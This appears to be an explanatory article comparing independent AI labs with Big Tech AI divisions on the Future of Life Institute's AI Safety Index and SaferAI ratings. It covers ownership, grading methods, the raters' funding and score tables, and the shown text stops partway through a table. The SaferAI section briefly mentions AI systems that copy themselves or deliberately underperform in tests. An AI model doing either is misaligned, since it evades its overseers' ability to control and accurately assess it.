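# What external AI safety ratings show about funding model and safety practice

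## Which AI developers are independent labs and which belong to a larger company?

External AI safety ratings are report cards that outside organisations publish on the companies building the most capable AI systems. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In the index, a panel of experts gives letter grades to nine developers. Another nonprofit, SaferAI, gives percentage scores to the risk management policies that developers publish.

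Among the companies on these report cards, Anthropic and OpenAI raise money from investors and earn it from customers. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit belong to corporations whose large advertising businesses can fund their AI work. Does this difference affect how carefully a company handles its models' risks?

Outside ratings seem a sensible way to study how funding relates to safety practice, because developers have reasons to flatter themselves when they describe their own safety work. In the Summer 2026 edition of its Index, the Future of Life Institute criticized leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI for talking reassuringly while their companies act otherwise, which makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The Index panel judges all nine developers on the same 37 indicators (an indicator is one item of evidence or one criterion), so a reader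 can compare a lab funded by investors with one that has a wealthy owner. That comparison requires deciding which group each lab belongs in, which is harder than it sounds.

### Two opposite predictions

The funding-model hypothesis is that the source of a developer's money affects how carefully it handles safety. People can believe that a given source makes a developer more careful or less careful.

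One version of the argument is that developers with a rich parent can be more cautious. If Google DeepMind holds a model back for three months of extra testing, Google's search advertising still pays the salaries. An independent lab has to persuade investors to fund its next, larger model, and a late release makes that harder. OpenAI is a fairly clear example. In June 2026 it took a first step towards selling shares to the public. In *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026), the analyst Nate Elliott said that the company had few other sources of the capital it needs and seemed to be losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic. A lab in that position has a strong reason not to delay its releases. A large parent also has other businesses to protect from lawsuits and scandal, which might make it even more cautious.

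The opposite argument favours independent labs. The head of an AI division can object to a release and be overruled by the parent's executives, who have products to defend and shareholders to please. The division usually can't rewrite the parent's charter to give safety more weight, whereas an independent lab's founders choose its legal form, decide who elects the board, and can give some power to people with no financial stake. This argument fits well with one of the Future of Life Institute's criticisms of Google DeepMind, that it remains unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without the agreement of executive leadership.

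Both accounts are plausible, but both have counterexamples. The same Index recommends that OpenAI, which has no parent company, remove its leadership's power to override its Safety Advisory Group, so the weakness at Google DeepMind is not unique to divisions. The institute also lists two independent labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, and two divisions, Google DeepMind and Meta, as having weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

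OpenAI's executives talk as if the source of a lab's money matters. In June the company said that some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company". *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September Altman, the chief executive, ruled out a stock market listing in 2026 and pointed to the work that safety and alignment would require. Taken at face value, his explanation implies that public shareholders would hinder that work. But a chief executive might also say this if the timing were bad for ordinary financial reasons, and Anthropic went ahead with its own listing two months later.

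### Some terms

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify and limit severe risks from its models, such as help with building biological weapons. It typically names dangerous abilities, sets thresholds for them, and lists the precautions that apply once a model crosses a threshold. A model card, or system card, is a report that a developer releases with a particular model, describing the tests it ran and their results. The card gives some evidence of whether the developer kept the commitments in its framework. Safety practice is what a developer does to find, reduce and oversee the risks of its models, which is distinct from what it publishes in either document.

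A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a legal duty to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. In Delaware, where many large American companies register, the law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each. Only shareholders above a minimum holding, not members of the public, can sue to enforce the duty.

A confounder is a third factor that affects both the funding model and the safety score, and so can create or hide a link between them. Suppose people who worry about AI tend to start their own companies and to spend more on safety. Independent labs would then score better even if independence itself had no effect on the score.

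### The nine developers

An independent lab is an AI developer funded by investors and its own revenue, with no parent company to cover its costs. A Big Tech division is an AI developer inside a large technology company whose other businesses can fund it. If a developer that spends more than it earns has to raise the difference from investors, it is an independent lab.

The table applies the test to the nine companies in the Summer 2026 Index, with ownership and listings as they stand in December 2026.

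| Developer | Who owns it | Who pays | Legal form | Stock market | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founders, staff, investors including Amazon and Google, public shareholders | Investors and customers | Delaware public benefit corporation | Nasdaq since November 2026 | Independent lab |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit has control; Microsoft and other investors hold stakes | Investors and customers | Public benefit corporation | Private; no listing in 2026 | Independent lab |
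| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's parent | Alphabet, largely from advertising | Part of Google | Alphabet trades on Nasdaq | Big Tech division |
| Meta | Meta Platforms | Meta, largely from advertising | AI unit within the company | Meta trades on Nasdaq | Big Tech division |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba Group | Alibaba, from online retail and cloud services | Business unit of the group | Alibaba trades in New York and Hong Kong | Big Tech division |
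| xAI | SpaceX, since February 2026 | SpaceX | Part of SpaceX | SpaceX has traded on Nasdaq since June 2026 | Disputed |
| Z.ai | Founders, earlier investors, public shareholders | Investors and customers | Chinese joint-stock company | Hong Kong since January 2026 | Independent lab |
| DeepSeek | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has control; outside investors since 2026 | A hedge fund at first, now outside investors too | Chinese limited company | Private; reports of a Shanghai listing in 2027 | Independent lab, with doubts |
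| Mistral | Founders and investors including ASML, Samsung and Nvidia | Investors and customers | French private company | Private | Independent lab |

The Index team stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. After that day, SpaceX listed its shares, DeepSeek's first outside funding round came to light, Mistral raised its largest sum so far and Anthropic went public. The July grades therefore describe a slightly different set of companies from the one in the table, and money that arrived in November can't explain them.

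The three divisions also differ from one another. Alibaba Cloud is a large business with paying customers for its computing services, and might be able to fund much of its model-building itself. It still belongs with the divisions because Alibaba owns it and can decide how much it spends.

### Anthropic and OpenAI: big investors, no parent

Anthropic's independence is open to question because Amazon and Google have invested billions of dollars in it and also rent it the computers it runs on. Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI, and held about 27% of it after a reorganisation in October 2025. Critics could fairly say that a lab that depends on a tech giant for both money and computers is effectively a division of that company.

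Anthropic's finances count against that reading, since the company does not currently need anyone to cover losses. On 26 October, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document a company must submit before selling shares to the American public. After reading the filing, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, according to Anthropic's investor page.

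Anthropic then sold shares at $83 each, a price it set on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). The sale totaled 1.127 billion shares, according to a closing notice two days later (Anthropic, 2026). Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of those, and the company sold the rest, raising roughly $91.6 billion before fees. Together with the earlier cash, that makes well over $200 billion.

This counts against the version of the hypothesis that favours divisions, which assumes that independent labs depend on each new funding round to survive, but Anthropic plainly doesn't. However, Mowshowitz also puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and $200 billion would cover only about a quarter of that. He interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. So Anthropic is still under pressure to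 move fast, though now more from contracts and competitors than from a shortage of money.

Anthropic's governance is good evidence that Amazon and Google don't run the company. Its founders hold a special Class F share that, on Mowshowitz's reading, will let them largely run the company indefinitely. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to keep the company to its public purpose. But the trust takes over only once enough founders have left, and the founders and employees together can overrule it. The arrangement is therefore weaker evidence that Anthropic has bound itself to anything.

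OpenAI's case is similar, though it has less money and a different structure. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and became a public benefit corporation in 2025, but O'Brien describes it as still "technically under the control of a nonprofit". He put its value at $852 billion in June and said it loses more money than it makes. Investors, including Microsoft, cover the loss, but Microsoft has no obligation to keep funding OpenAI and cannot absorb it into its own business. Both companies count as independent labs, though both have powerful suppliers.

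### DeepSeek: a parent of the wrong kind

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, is neither clearly independent nor clearly part of a larger company. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he also founded, and the fund covered its costs for most of its history. That financial support makes DeepSeek look like a division of a larger company, as Google DeepMind is. But High-Flyer trades securities and has no search engine or social network to fill with AI features, so there is little reason to worry that a parent's products will override safety.

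The description of DeepSeek as "a lab that a hedge fund pays for" is out of date. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek first took outside money in June 2026, in a round that Liang led and that left him firmly in charge. A larger round followed in the autumn. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes its backers as a mix of Chinese technology investors and powerful state institutions, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that Tencent, the battery maker CATL and China Mobile appear in the company registers.

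Tencent, a tech giant with AI models of its own, has invested in DeepSeek but has not become its new parent company. The business reporter 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* that the second round increased DeepSeek's registered capital by about 21%, which gives the new investors around 17% of the enlarged company between them. Tencent supplied just under a tenth of the money in their joint investment vehicle, so its share of this round works out at less than 2% of DeepSeek. Liang owns 99% of the firm that manages the vehicle. 刘 also cites media reports that state capital made up 27% of the round and that DeepSeek plans a Shanghai listing for 2027.

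DeepSeek therefore counts as an independent lab. This is a judgement call for the July 2026 grades, because all the evidence behind those grades dates from when High-Flyer was still DeepSeek's main funder.

### Z.ai and Mistral: independent, but not like Anthropic

Z.ai and Mistral clearly count as independent labs, but they show that the label is a limited guide to safety practice. Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. By June its shares had risen about 2,000%, and it was considering another sale worth billions of dollars and hoped to issue shares in Shanghai as well, according to The Business Times' *Zhipu said to weigh multibillion-dollar share sale in Hong Kong* (2026). Z.ai raises money from investors rather than a parent company. But the Future of Life Institute notes that it has no published safety framework, and attributes its rating largely to Chinese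 regulators' rules.

Mistral, the French developer, sells mainly to businesses and governments that don't want to depend on American suppliers. Its models are open-weight, so customers can download them and run them on their own machines. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced €3 billion in new funding at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung Electronics led the round, and the chip companies ASML and Nvidia took part. In *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?*, Boero (2026) asked who was really funding the "French champion". Its funders are investors, and no single one of them owns the company. The Index describes Mistral's leaders as playing down the risks of advanced AI, and at times dismissing them.

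The version of the hypothesis that favours independent labs says only that an independent lab *can* bind itself to safety. Z.ai and Mistral have had the same freedom as Anthropic and have used it differently. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only public benefit corporations in the independent group, so any advantage the group shows might come from those two companies, or from their legal form, rather than from the funding model. Legal form may even affect the grades directly, since one of the Index's indicators is "Company Structure & Mandate".

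### xAI: two ways to count it

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the case that no definition settles. It raised its own money until February 2026, when it became part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Xinhua's *SpaceX to debut on Nasdaq at 1.77 trln USD valuation* (2026) lists three businesses for the combined company: space launches, satellite internet and AI. On paper, then, xAI is now a developer inside a large technology company whose other businesses can pay for it.

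In practice, SpaceX's other businesses may not be able to fund its AI division. O'Brien counted SpaceX among the companies losing more than they make, and wrote that it was presenting itself to investors as an "AI-focused space company". In June it sold $75 billion of shares. Ruwitch's *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (2026) describes the sale as the first of three giant listings by AI companies expected this year. Space Daily's *SpaceX raises a record $75 billion in its Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists computing power for AI among the stated uses for the money. A parent that has to sell shares to pay for its AI division gives that division little protection from financial pressure. Joining SpaceX also didn't give xAI a new boss whose commercial goals might override the old ones, since Musk already ran xAI and keeps strong voting control of SpaceX.

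xAI is also hard to classify because SpaceX had owned it for only about four months when the Index team stopped gathering evidence, so some of what the panel graded must date from before the acquisition. The classification affects the comparison because xAI is one of three companies with a failing grade and lowers the average of whichever group it is placed in.

The comparison of scores therefore needs two codings, that is, two ways of sorting the same nine companies:

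- **xAI as an independent lab.** Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral make up the independent group, against Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud. This treats xAI as the company its founder built and funded for most of its life.
- **xAI as a division.** Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral face Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba Cloud and xAI. This follows the ownership on the day the evidence closed, and it is the more literal reading of the definitions.

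## How do the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI arrive at their scores?

For the AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute's staff gather evidence on each company. Seven expert reviewers read it and award letter grades, which the institute averages. SaferAI's researchers read only each company's safety framework and mark it against a checklist of 65 criteria. A company's general reputation can sway the reviewers, and the checklist favours companies that write the most thorough policies. Because the comparison splits only nine companies into two groups, a quirk in either method could change which group scores higher.

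### What the Index reviewers see

The Future of Life Institute first chooses which companies to assess. For the Summer 2026 edition, it used the 11 April 2026 rankings from Arena, a leaderboard that compares models by users' votes, and considered which developers were still investing in the most capable systems. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which probably helped Mistral, the only European company on the list, qualify. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its research towards superintelligence. The Index doesn't include Amazon and Microsoft, which also build models, so its Big Tech group is very small and one unusual company can dominate the group's average.

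The institute sorts its 37 indicators into six domains. The table lists them, with Anthropic's grades as an example.

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers | Anthropic's grade | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing, rewards for finding flaws | C+ | 2.3 |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use | B- | 2.7 |
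| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the published policy identifies, measures, reduces and governs risks | B- | 2.7 |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling much more capable systems | D+ | 1.3 |
| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and whistleblowing | B | 3.0 |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published specifications, voluntary pledges, incident reports, policy positions | B+ | 3.3 |

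For each indicator in the Index, the institute's staff set out what they know about all nine companies and explain why the topic is worth including. Reviewers read the material for a whole domain and give each company a single grade for that domain, rather than scoring each indicator separately.

The staff sent their evidence to the reviewers on 3 June, the day collection closed. Most of it was public: model cards, research papers, company policies, interviews with executives, and news reports. The staff preferred a company's own documents to other people's accounts, but used investigative journalism to fill in what companies had not disclosed. They could not verify companies' claims and assumed that official reports were true.

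Other organisations supplied some of the material for the Index. Stanford researchers and the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, run several of the benchmarks (standard tests used to score models) in the Current Harms domain. AI Lab Watch, a site where Zach Stein-Perlman tracks AI companies' safety work, provided a record of those companies' research. SaferAI shared its criteria and evidence for the Safety Frameworks domain, but the Index panel did all the grading.

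The institute also emailed each company a 35-question survey on 20 April. Sixteen questions concern whistleblowing policies, and others cover outside testing and how companies use new models internally before release. This year the institute asked for more detail on outside evaluators, including whether each has financial or other ties to the company that hired it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which have the four lowest scores, did not.

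Not replying to the survey can lower a company's grade because reviewers have less information and because replying is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators. Weak practices could also lead a company not to reply, since a company with no whistleblowing policy has little to report in a survey about whistleblowing. The companies that didn't reply include both independent labs and a Big Tech division, so non-response could distort either group's average.

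Chinese and American companies were hard to compare fairly because American developers make many voluntary commitments, whereas Chinese ones answer more to laws, draft rules and official standards. The institute's staff summarised the relevant Chinese rules and let the reviewers decide which should count for more. They also supplied notes on the EU's code of practice for AI and on laws in California, New York and Illinois, as context rather than scoring criteria. Two reviewers could therefore look at the same facts about Alibaba Cloud and reasonably disagree about how much credit it deserves for obeying the law.

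### How seven opinions become one number

Six of the seven reviewers work at universities. The best known is Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing also heads a Chinese safety institute, and Robert Trager directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. David Krueger, Sharon Li and Tegan Maharaj research machine learning or its risks. The seventh reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation.

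Each reviewer grades only the domains that match their expertise. They compare each company with a fixed standard, not with its rivals, so in principle all nine could get the same grade. Letter grades convert to points on the American university scale, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

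Reviewers decide how much each indicator counts within its domain, but the six domains always count equally. If a reviewer weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, each of the four in Governance & Accountability would make up about 4% of the overall score, and each of the ten in Information Sharing would make up less than 2%. A company's legal structure could therefore count for more than twice as much as its decision to publish the instructions it gives its chatbot. Nobody outside the panel knows the weights reviewers actually use. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their discretion and keeping their grades consistent.

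The institute also keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers broadly agreed or whether a C is the average of an A and an F. Without that information, small gaps between companies mean very little. If one of three reviewers raised a company's grade in one domain from a D to a D+, its domain score would rise by 0.1 and its overall score by nearly 0.02, which is more than Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba Cloud.

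Anthropic's six letter grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3 points. Their unweighted average is 2.55, but the published score is 2.66.

The difference arises because a domain score can fall between two letter grades. If three reviewers give a company B-, B and B, the average is 2.9. The institute can print only a letter for the domain but uses the exact figure to calculate the overall score, so recalculating that score from the letters loses precision.

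The institute also appears to round scores down instead of to the nearest letter. Anthropic's score of 2.66 is only 0.04 short of a B-, but its overall grade is a C+. For all nine companies, the published score is higher than the average of the six letter grades. Rounding to the nearest letter would make it higher for some companies and lower for others.

The grade cutoffs affect which companies fail. An F covers every score from 0 up to 0.7, about twice the range of any other grade. xAI's 0.65 and DeepSeek's 0.47 are nearer to a D- than to zero, so only Mistral would have failed if scores were rounded to the nearest grade. OpenAI's 2.28 falls just short of a C+, and the Future of Life Institute's report gives it a C in the score table but a C+ in the text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the C. The numerical scores are therefore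 a better basis than the letter grades for comparing groups of companies.

### Four editions of the Index

The institute has published four editions, and each one after the first added a company.

| Edition | Published | Companies | Who was in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | December 2024 | 6 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu (now Z.ai) |
| Summer 2025 | July 2025 | 7 | The same six and DeepSeek |
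| Winter 2025 | December 2025 | 8 | The same seven and Alibaba Cloud |
| Summer 2026 | July 2026 | 9 | The same eight and Mistral |

The first list comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Experts*, and the second from Hardin (2025), *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*. All three newcomers scored below 1 in Summer 2026. Adding them to the Index would therefore have lowered the average across all companies, even if every company had kept the same practices. Comparing scores over time requires using only the companies that were in both editions.

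The panel has changed too. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the institute's president, invited the seven reviewers for the first edition. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the institute favoured academics and nonprofit leaders to limit conflicts of interest. Briefly's *Your favorite AI tool barely scraped by this safety review* reports that the Winter 2025 panel had eight members. The Summer 2026 panel has seven again, and since Trager is new, two of the winter reviewers must have left. When only a few people grade a domain, replacing one strict reviewer with a lenient one could change every company's score.

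The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 edition kept all 35 indicators from Winter 2025 and added two, both in Current Harms. One covers serious incidents and how companies responded to them, and the other covers military use. The additions partly address a complaint from a reviewer on the panel, who called the domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute accepts the criticism. It says readers should treat benchmark results as a floor, and that it plans to cover more of the harms that are hard to measure, such as suicides and the loss of independent thinking.

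The new indicators make the Current Harms domain more realistic but harder to compare with earlier versions. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for its military work, a topic that had no indicator of its own six months earlier. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) makes the fair point that the panel's view of a company's military work is an assessment, not evidence that its model is unsafe. A lower grade in this domain could reflect worse behaviour, a broader definition of harm, or a reviewer's opinion of defence contracts.

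### How SaferAI marks a safety framework

SaferAI can only rate companies that have a safety framework. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish one, and SaferAI rates the twelve that did. Five of them are also in the Index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The other seven are Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA. Mistral and Z.ai made the promise but had not published a framework when SaferAI did its scoring, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had not made the promise.

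The 65 criteria adapt risk management standards from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They fall under four headings, which SaferAI calls dimensions:

- **Risk identification** covers how a company finds out what could go wrong, including dangers that nobody has described yet.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk it will accept, and what measurements would show that it is near the limit.
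- **Risk treatment** covers what it will do to keep models secure, stop people misusing them, and watch for trouble after release.
- **Risk governance** covers who makes the decisions, who checks them, and what the company tells outsiders.

Each criterion has its own checklist. One criterion requires a company to state the maximum risk it will accept in each area, such as an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks or a number of deaths from biological weapons. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the subject and 10% if it only acknowledges it. The other possible scores are 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. Vague wording lowers the score, so "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". On some criteria, a company can get a high score in either of two ways. For example, thorough outside evaluations can make up for weak internal ones.

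SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, giving 780 scores in all. It publishes its reasons for each score, with relevant quotations from the company's framework and suggestions for improvement, in more than 100,000 words altogether. This is a big advantage over the Index. A company with a D in Existential Safety on the Index can't tell which reviewer marked it down, but a company that disputes a SaferAI score can point to the sentence it thinks SaferAI misread.

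SaferAI's scores still depend on judgement. One researcher gave the initial marks for three of the four dimensions, another marked governance, and two more then checked everything for consistency. The dimensions are weighted equally, so three quarters of each company's total started from one person's judgement. SaferAI acknowledges that reasonable people might disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, and it publishes its reasons to address this.

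Details can make a large difference to SaferAI's scores for covering known risks. SaferAI checks whether a company's framework covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI systems. Google DeepMind's framework is the only one that covers all four, but it scores 43%, while OpenAI's scores 63%. OpenAI gets credit for dividing the danger of AI acting on its own into separate categories, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately underperform in tests.

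That is probably only part of the explanation. SaferAI's scale has no mark of 43 or 63, so those scores are presumably averages. A neighbouring criterion requires companies to justify the risks they leave out, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 score more than 10% on it. Google DeepMind would average 42.5% if it scored 75% for coverage and 10% for justifying exclusions, and OpenAI would average 62.5% if it scored 75% and 50%. Both averages round to the published scores. Other combinations are possible, but with these scores the companies tie on coverage, and OpenAI leads only because it scores higher for justifying its exclusions.

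In the final step, SaferAI averages a company's four scores. Anthropic scores 26% for identification, 21% for analysis, 41% for treatment and 49% for governance. The average is 34.25%, which SaferAI publishes as 34%.

SaferAI deliberately measures AI companies against industries that have had decades to develop their methods, and the highest score among the twelve companies is 34%. To show what is feasible now, its researchers combined the best marks that any company had earned on each criterion. A company that matched all of them would score 54%. The median score is 18%, so at least half of the companies could triple their scores by adopting provisions that competitors have already published.

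The scores also depend more on whether a company has made a commitment than on how good the commitment is. A company can earn credit for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model.

### From five points to percentages

SaferAI began with a different scale and a broader set of evidence. Chow (2024), in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, reported that the first ratings used a scale from 0 to 5 and covered six companies, whose scores ranged from 0 for xAI to 2.2 for Anthropic. A company needed more than 4 to be labeled "strong", according to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's own account of the system. Researchers assessed how companies looked for flaws in their models, analyzed possible threats, and acted to reduce them. They read everything a company had made public, including system cards and research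 papers.

By July 2025 SaferAI had switched to percentages and 65 criteria, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. It had also started counting only the framework. SaferAI explains that a framework commits a company to doing something repeatedly, while a research paper may describe an experiment the company never repeated. It adds that model cards vary in detail, even between models from the same company, and that some companies publish far more than others, which could tilt the ratings towards larger companies.

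That last reason is directly relevant to the funding-model hypothesis, because a division with a rich parent company can afford to publish a lot of research. Under the old rules, this might have raised the division's score without making its models any safer. The new rules remove most of that advantage.

SaferAI's ratings don't count good work that a company has not written into its framework. Semafor reported that Google DeepMind objected to its rating because it left out some of the company's safety work. SaferAI's general answer is that it chose practices which companies ought to commit to in public. A low score then means that the framework, read at face value, describes inadequate risk management. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't refute Google DeepMind's objection, because SaferAI concedes that its ratings would underrate a company with a thin framework and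 a careful safety team.

The change of method also means the scores can't be compared over time. Anthropic scored 2.2 out of 5 in 2024, equivalent to 44%, and later scored 34%. The drop doesn't show whether Anthropic became less careful, because SaferAI had changed both the questions and the evidence.

SaferAI's 34% score is for the policy that Anthropic published in May 2025. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, after SaferAI had finished scoring. SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Index panel graded Anthropic after the February change and criticised the company for weakening its pledge to pause, so the 34% and the 2.66 apply to different policies.

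### Who runs and pays for the ratings

The Future of Life Institute takes no money from the companies it grades, and it refuses donations from Big Tech, from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks), and from governments. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who became rich through cryptocurrency. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes his 2021 gift as large and unconditional. Elon Musk funded the institute's first grant programme soon after its founding in 2014, long before he started xAI. That funding does not appear to have made the institute lenient towards xAI, which received an F.

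Jaan Tallinn, an investor who helped create Skype, has been on the institute's board since it began and has donated to it in the past. The institute says that he is one of five directors and follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the rest. Chow named him as one of SaferAI's two main funders in 2024, alongside Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give away money. Tallinn also led the first large investment round, in 2021, for Anthropic, the company that both raters put first.

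Tallinn has other financial links to the Index. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists grants that advisers recommended to him in 2025. They include $311,000 for SaferAI, of which $111,000 depended on other donors also giving, and $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, which supplied research evidence for the Index. The list also includes two reviewers' organisations, with $516,000 for Encode and $311,000 for Trager's centre at Oxford.

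Tallinn's investments are a weak explanation for Anthropic's lead. He doesn't grade the companies, and the institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. The panel also criticized Anthropic harshly, and one reviewer said the company's retreat on its safety framework undermined frameworks "across the board". SaferAI publishes its reasons, so a biased score there would be fairly easy to expose.

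A shared outlook seems a more likely source of bias than money. Few donors fund work on extreme risks from AI, so the people who fund, staff and judge these ratings often know one another and worry about the same things. A company whose founders belong to the same social circle will probably address those worries in terms that reviewers recognise. That would help Anthropic even if Tallinn had never invested in it.

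The institute is also a campaigning organisation. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. One of the ten Information Sharing indicators is now whether a company has endorsed that statement. This is a strange indicator for a grader to include, because a company could sincerely disagree with the statement and still take great care over its models, but its effect on any overall score must be small.

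SaferAI, a French nonprofit founded by Siméon Campos in 2023, is less open about its funding. On Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects, it says that it cannot publish a detailed list of its funders, though they include institutions and individuals "from the wider AI safety space". An organisation that marks companies on transparency could be expected to name its own donors. SaferAI also lists as an adviser a former head of Microsoft's government affairs work in the EU. Microsoft is one of the twelve companies it rates, and its score of 18% is exactly the median, which gives no hint of favouritism.

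SaferAI discloses a more direct conflict of interest. It helped write the safety framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and then rated it. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. The reason may be that people who know a checklist well tend to write documents that satisfy it, rather than that the scorers were lenient. G42 did best on governance, where a company can gain a lot by setting out who is responsible for what. But that explanation is also troubling, because it suggests that good drafting advice can lift a company above much larger developers. G42 isn't in the Index, and excluding it from SaferAI's ratings would leave the median unchanged at 18%.

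## Do independent labs score higher than Big Tech divisions?

Independent labs do not reliably score higher than Big Tech divisions. In the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the divisions average higher if xAI counts as an independent lab and lower if it counts as a division. The difference is under 0.2 points either way, less than the step from a C to a C+. Independent labs score slightly higher in SaferAI's percentage ratings, but that lead depends on Anthropic and OpenAI.

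### Index scores since 2024

The table gives every overall score from the four editions, on the Index's scale from 0 to 4.3. A dash means the company was not in that edition.

| Company | Group | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent lab | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Independent lab | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Big Tech division | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
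| Meta | Big Tech division | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Independent lab | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Big Tech division | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | Independent lab, disputed since February 2026 | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Independent lab | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Independent lab | – | – | – | 0.33 |

Anthropic has come first in every edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. OpenAI trailed Google DeepMind in the first edition, overtook it in Summer 2025 and has stayed ahead. Scores below these three are much less steady. DeepSeek rose from 0.37 to 1.02 in half a year and then fell to 0.47, and xAI lost nearly half its score between the last two editions. Most of the companies with unsteady scores are independent labs, so that group's average is unsteady too.

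In Summer 2026, independent labs hold the top two places and the bottom two (the bottom three if xAI counts as independent). This is weak evidence that independence leaves a lab free to bind itself to safety but doesn't make it do so. Counting xAI, six of the nine companies are independent labs, so a random ranking would put independent labs in both first and last place about 42% of the time (6/9 × 5/8). The pattern also hasn't held in every edition, since a Big Tech division came last in two of the four (Meta in 2024 and Alibaba Cloud in Winter 2025).

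### Group averages

In the Summer 2026 edition, which group has the higher average depends on how xAI is classified, because its score of 0.65 lowers the average of whichever group includes it. If xAI counts as an independent lab, the six independent labs average 1.21 (7.27 in total) and the three Big Tech divisions average 1.40 (4.20 in total). If it counts as a division, the five remaining independent labs average 1.32 and the four divisions average 1.21.

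Only Summer 2026 needs both codings, because SpaceX didn't own xAI until February of that year. *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, now lists the company as "SpaceXAI (formerly xAI)". The new name fits the coding of xAI as a division, but it doesn't show whether SpaceX can afford to protect its AI unit from financial pressure.

The next table shows the group averages for each edition and the gap between them. A positive gap means independent labs scored higher. The last three columns repeat the calculation for the six companies that appear in all four editions, for the five American-owned companies, and for those five excluding Anthropic.

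| Edition | Independent labs | Divisions | Gap | Gap, same six companies | Gap, American-owned | Gap, American-owned without Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.33 | 1.10 | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.30 | −0.07 |
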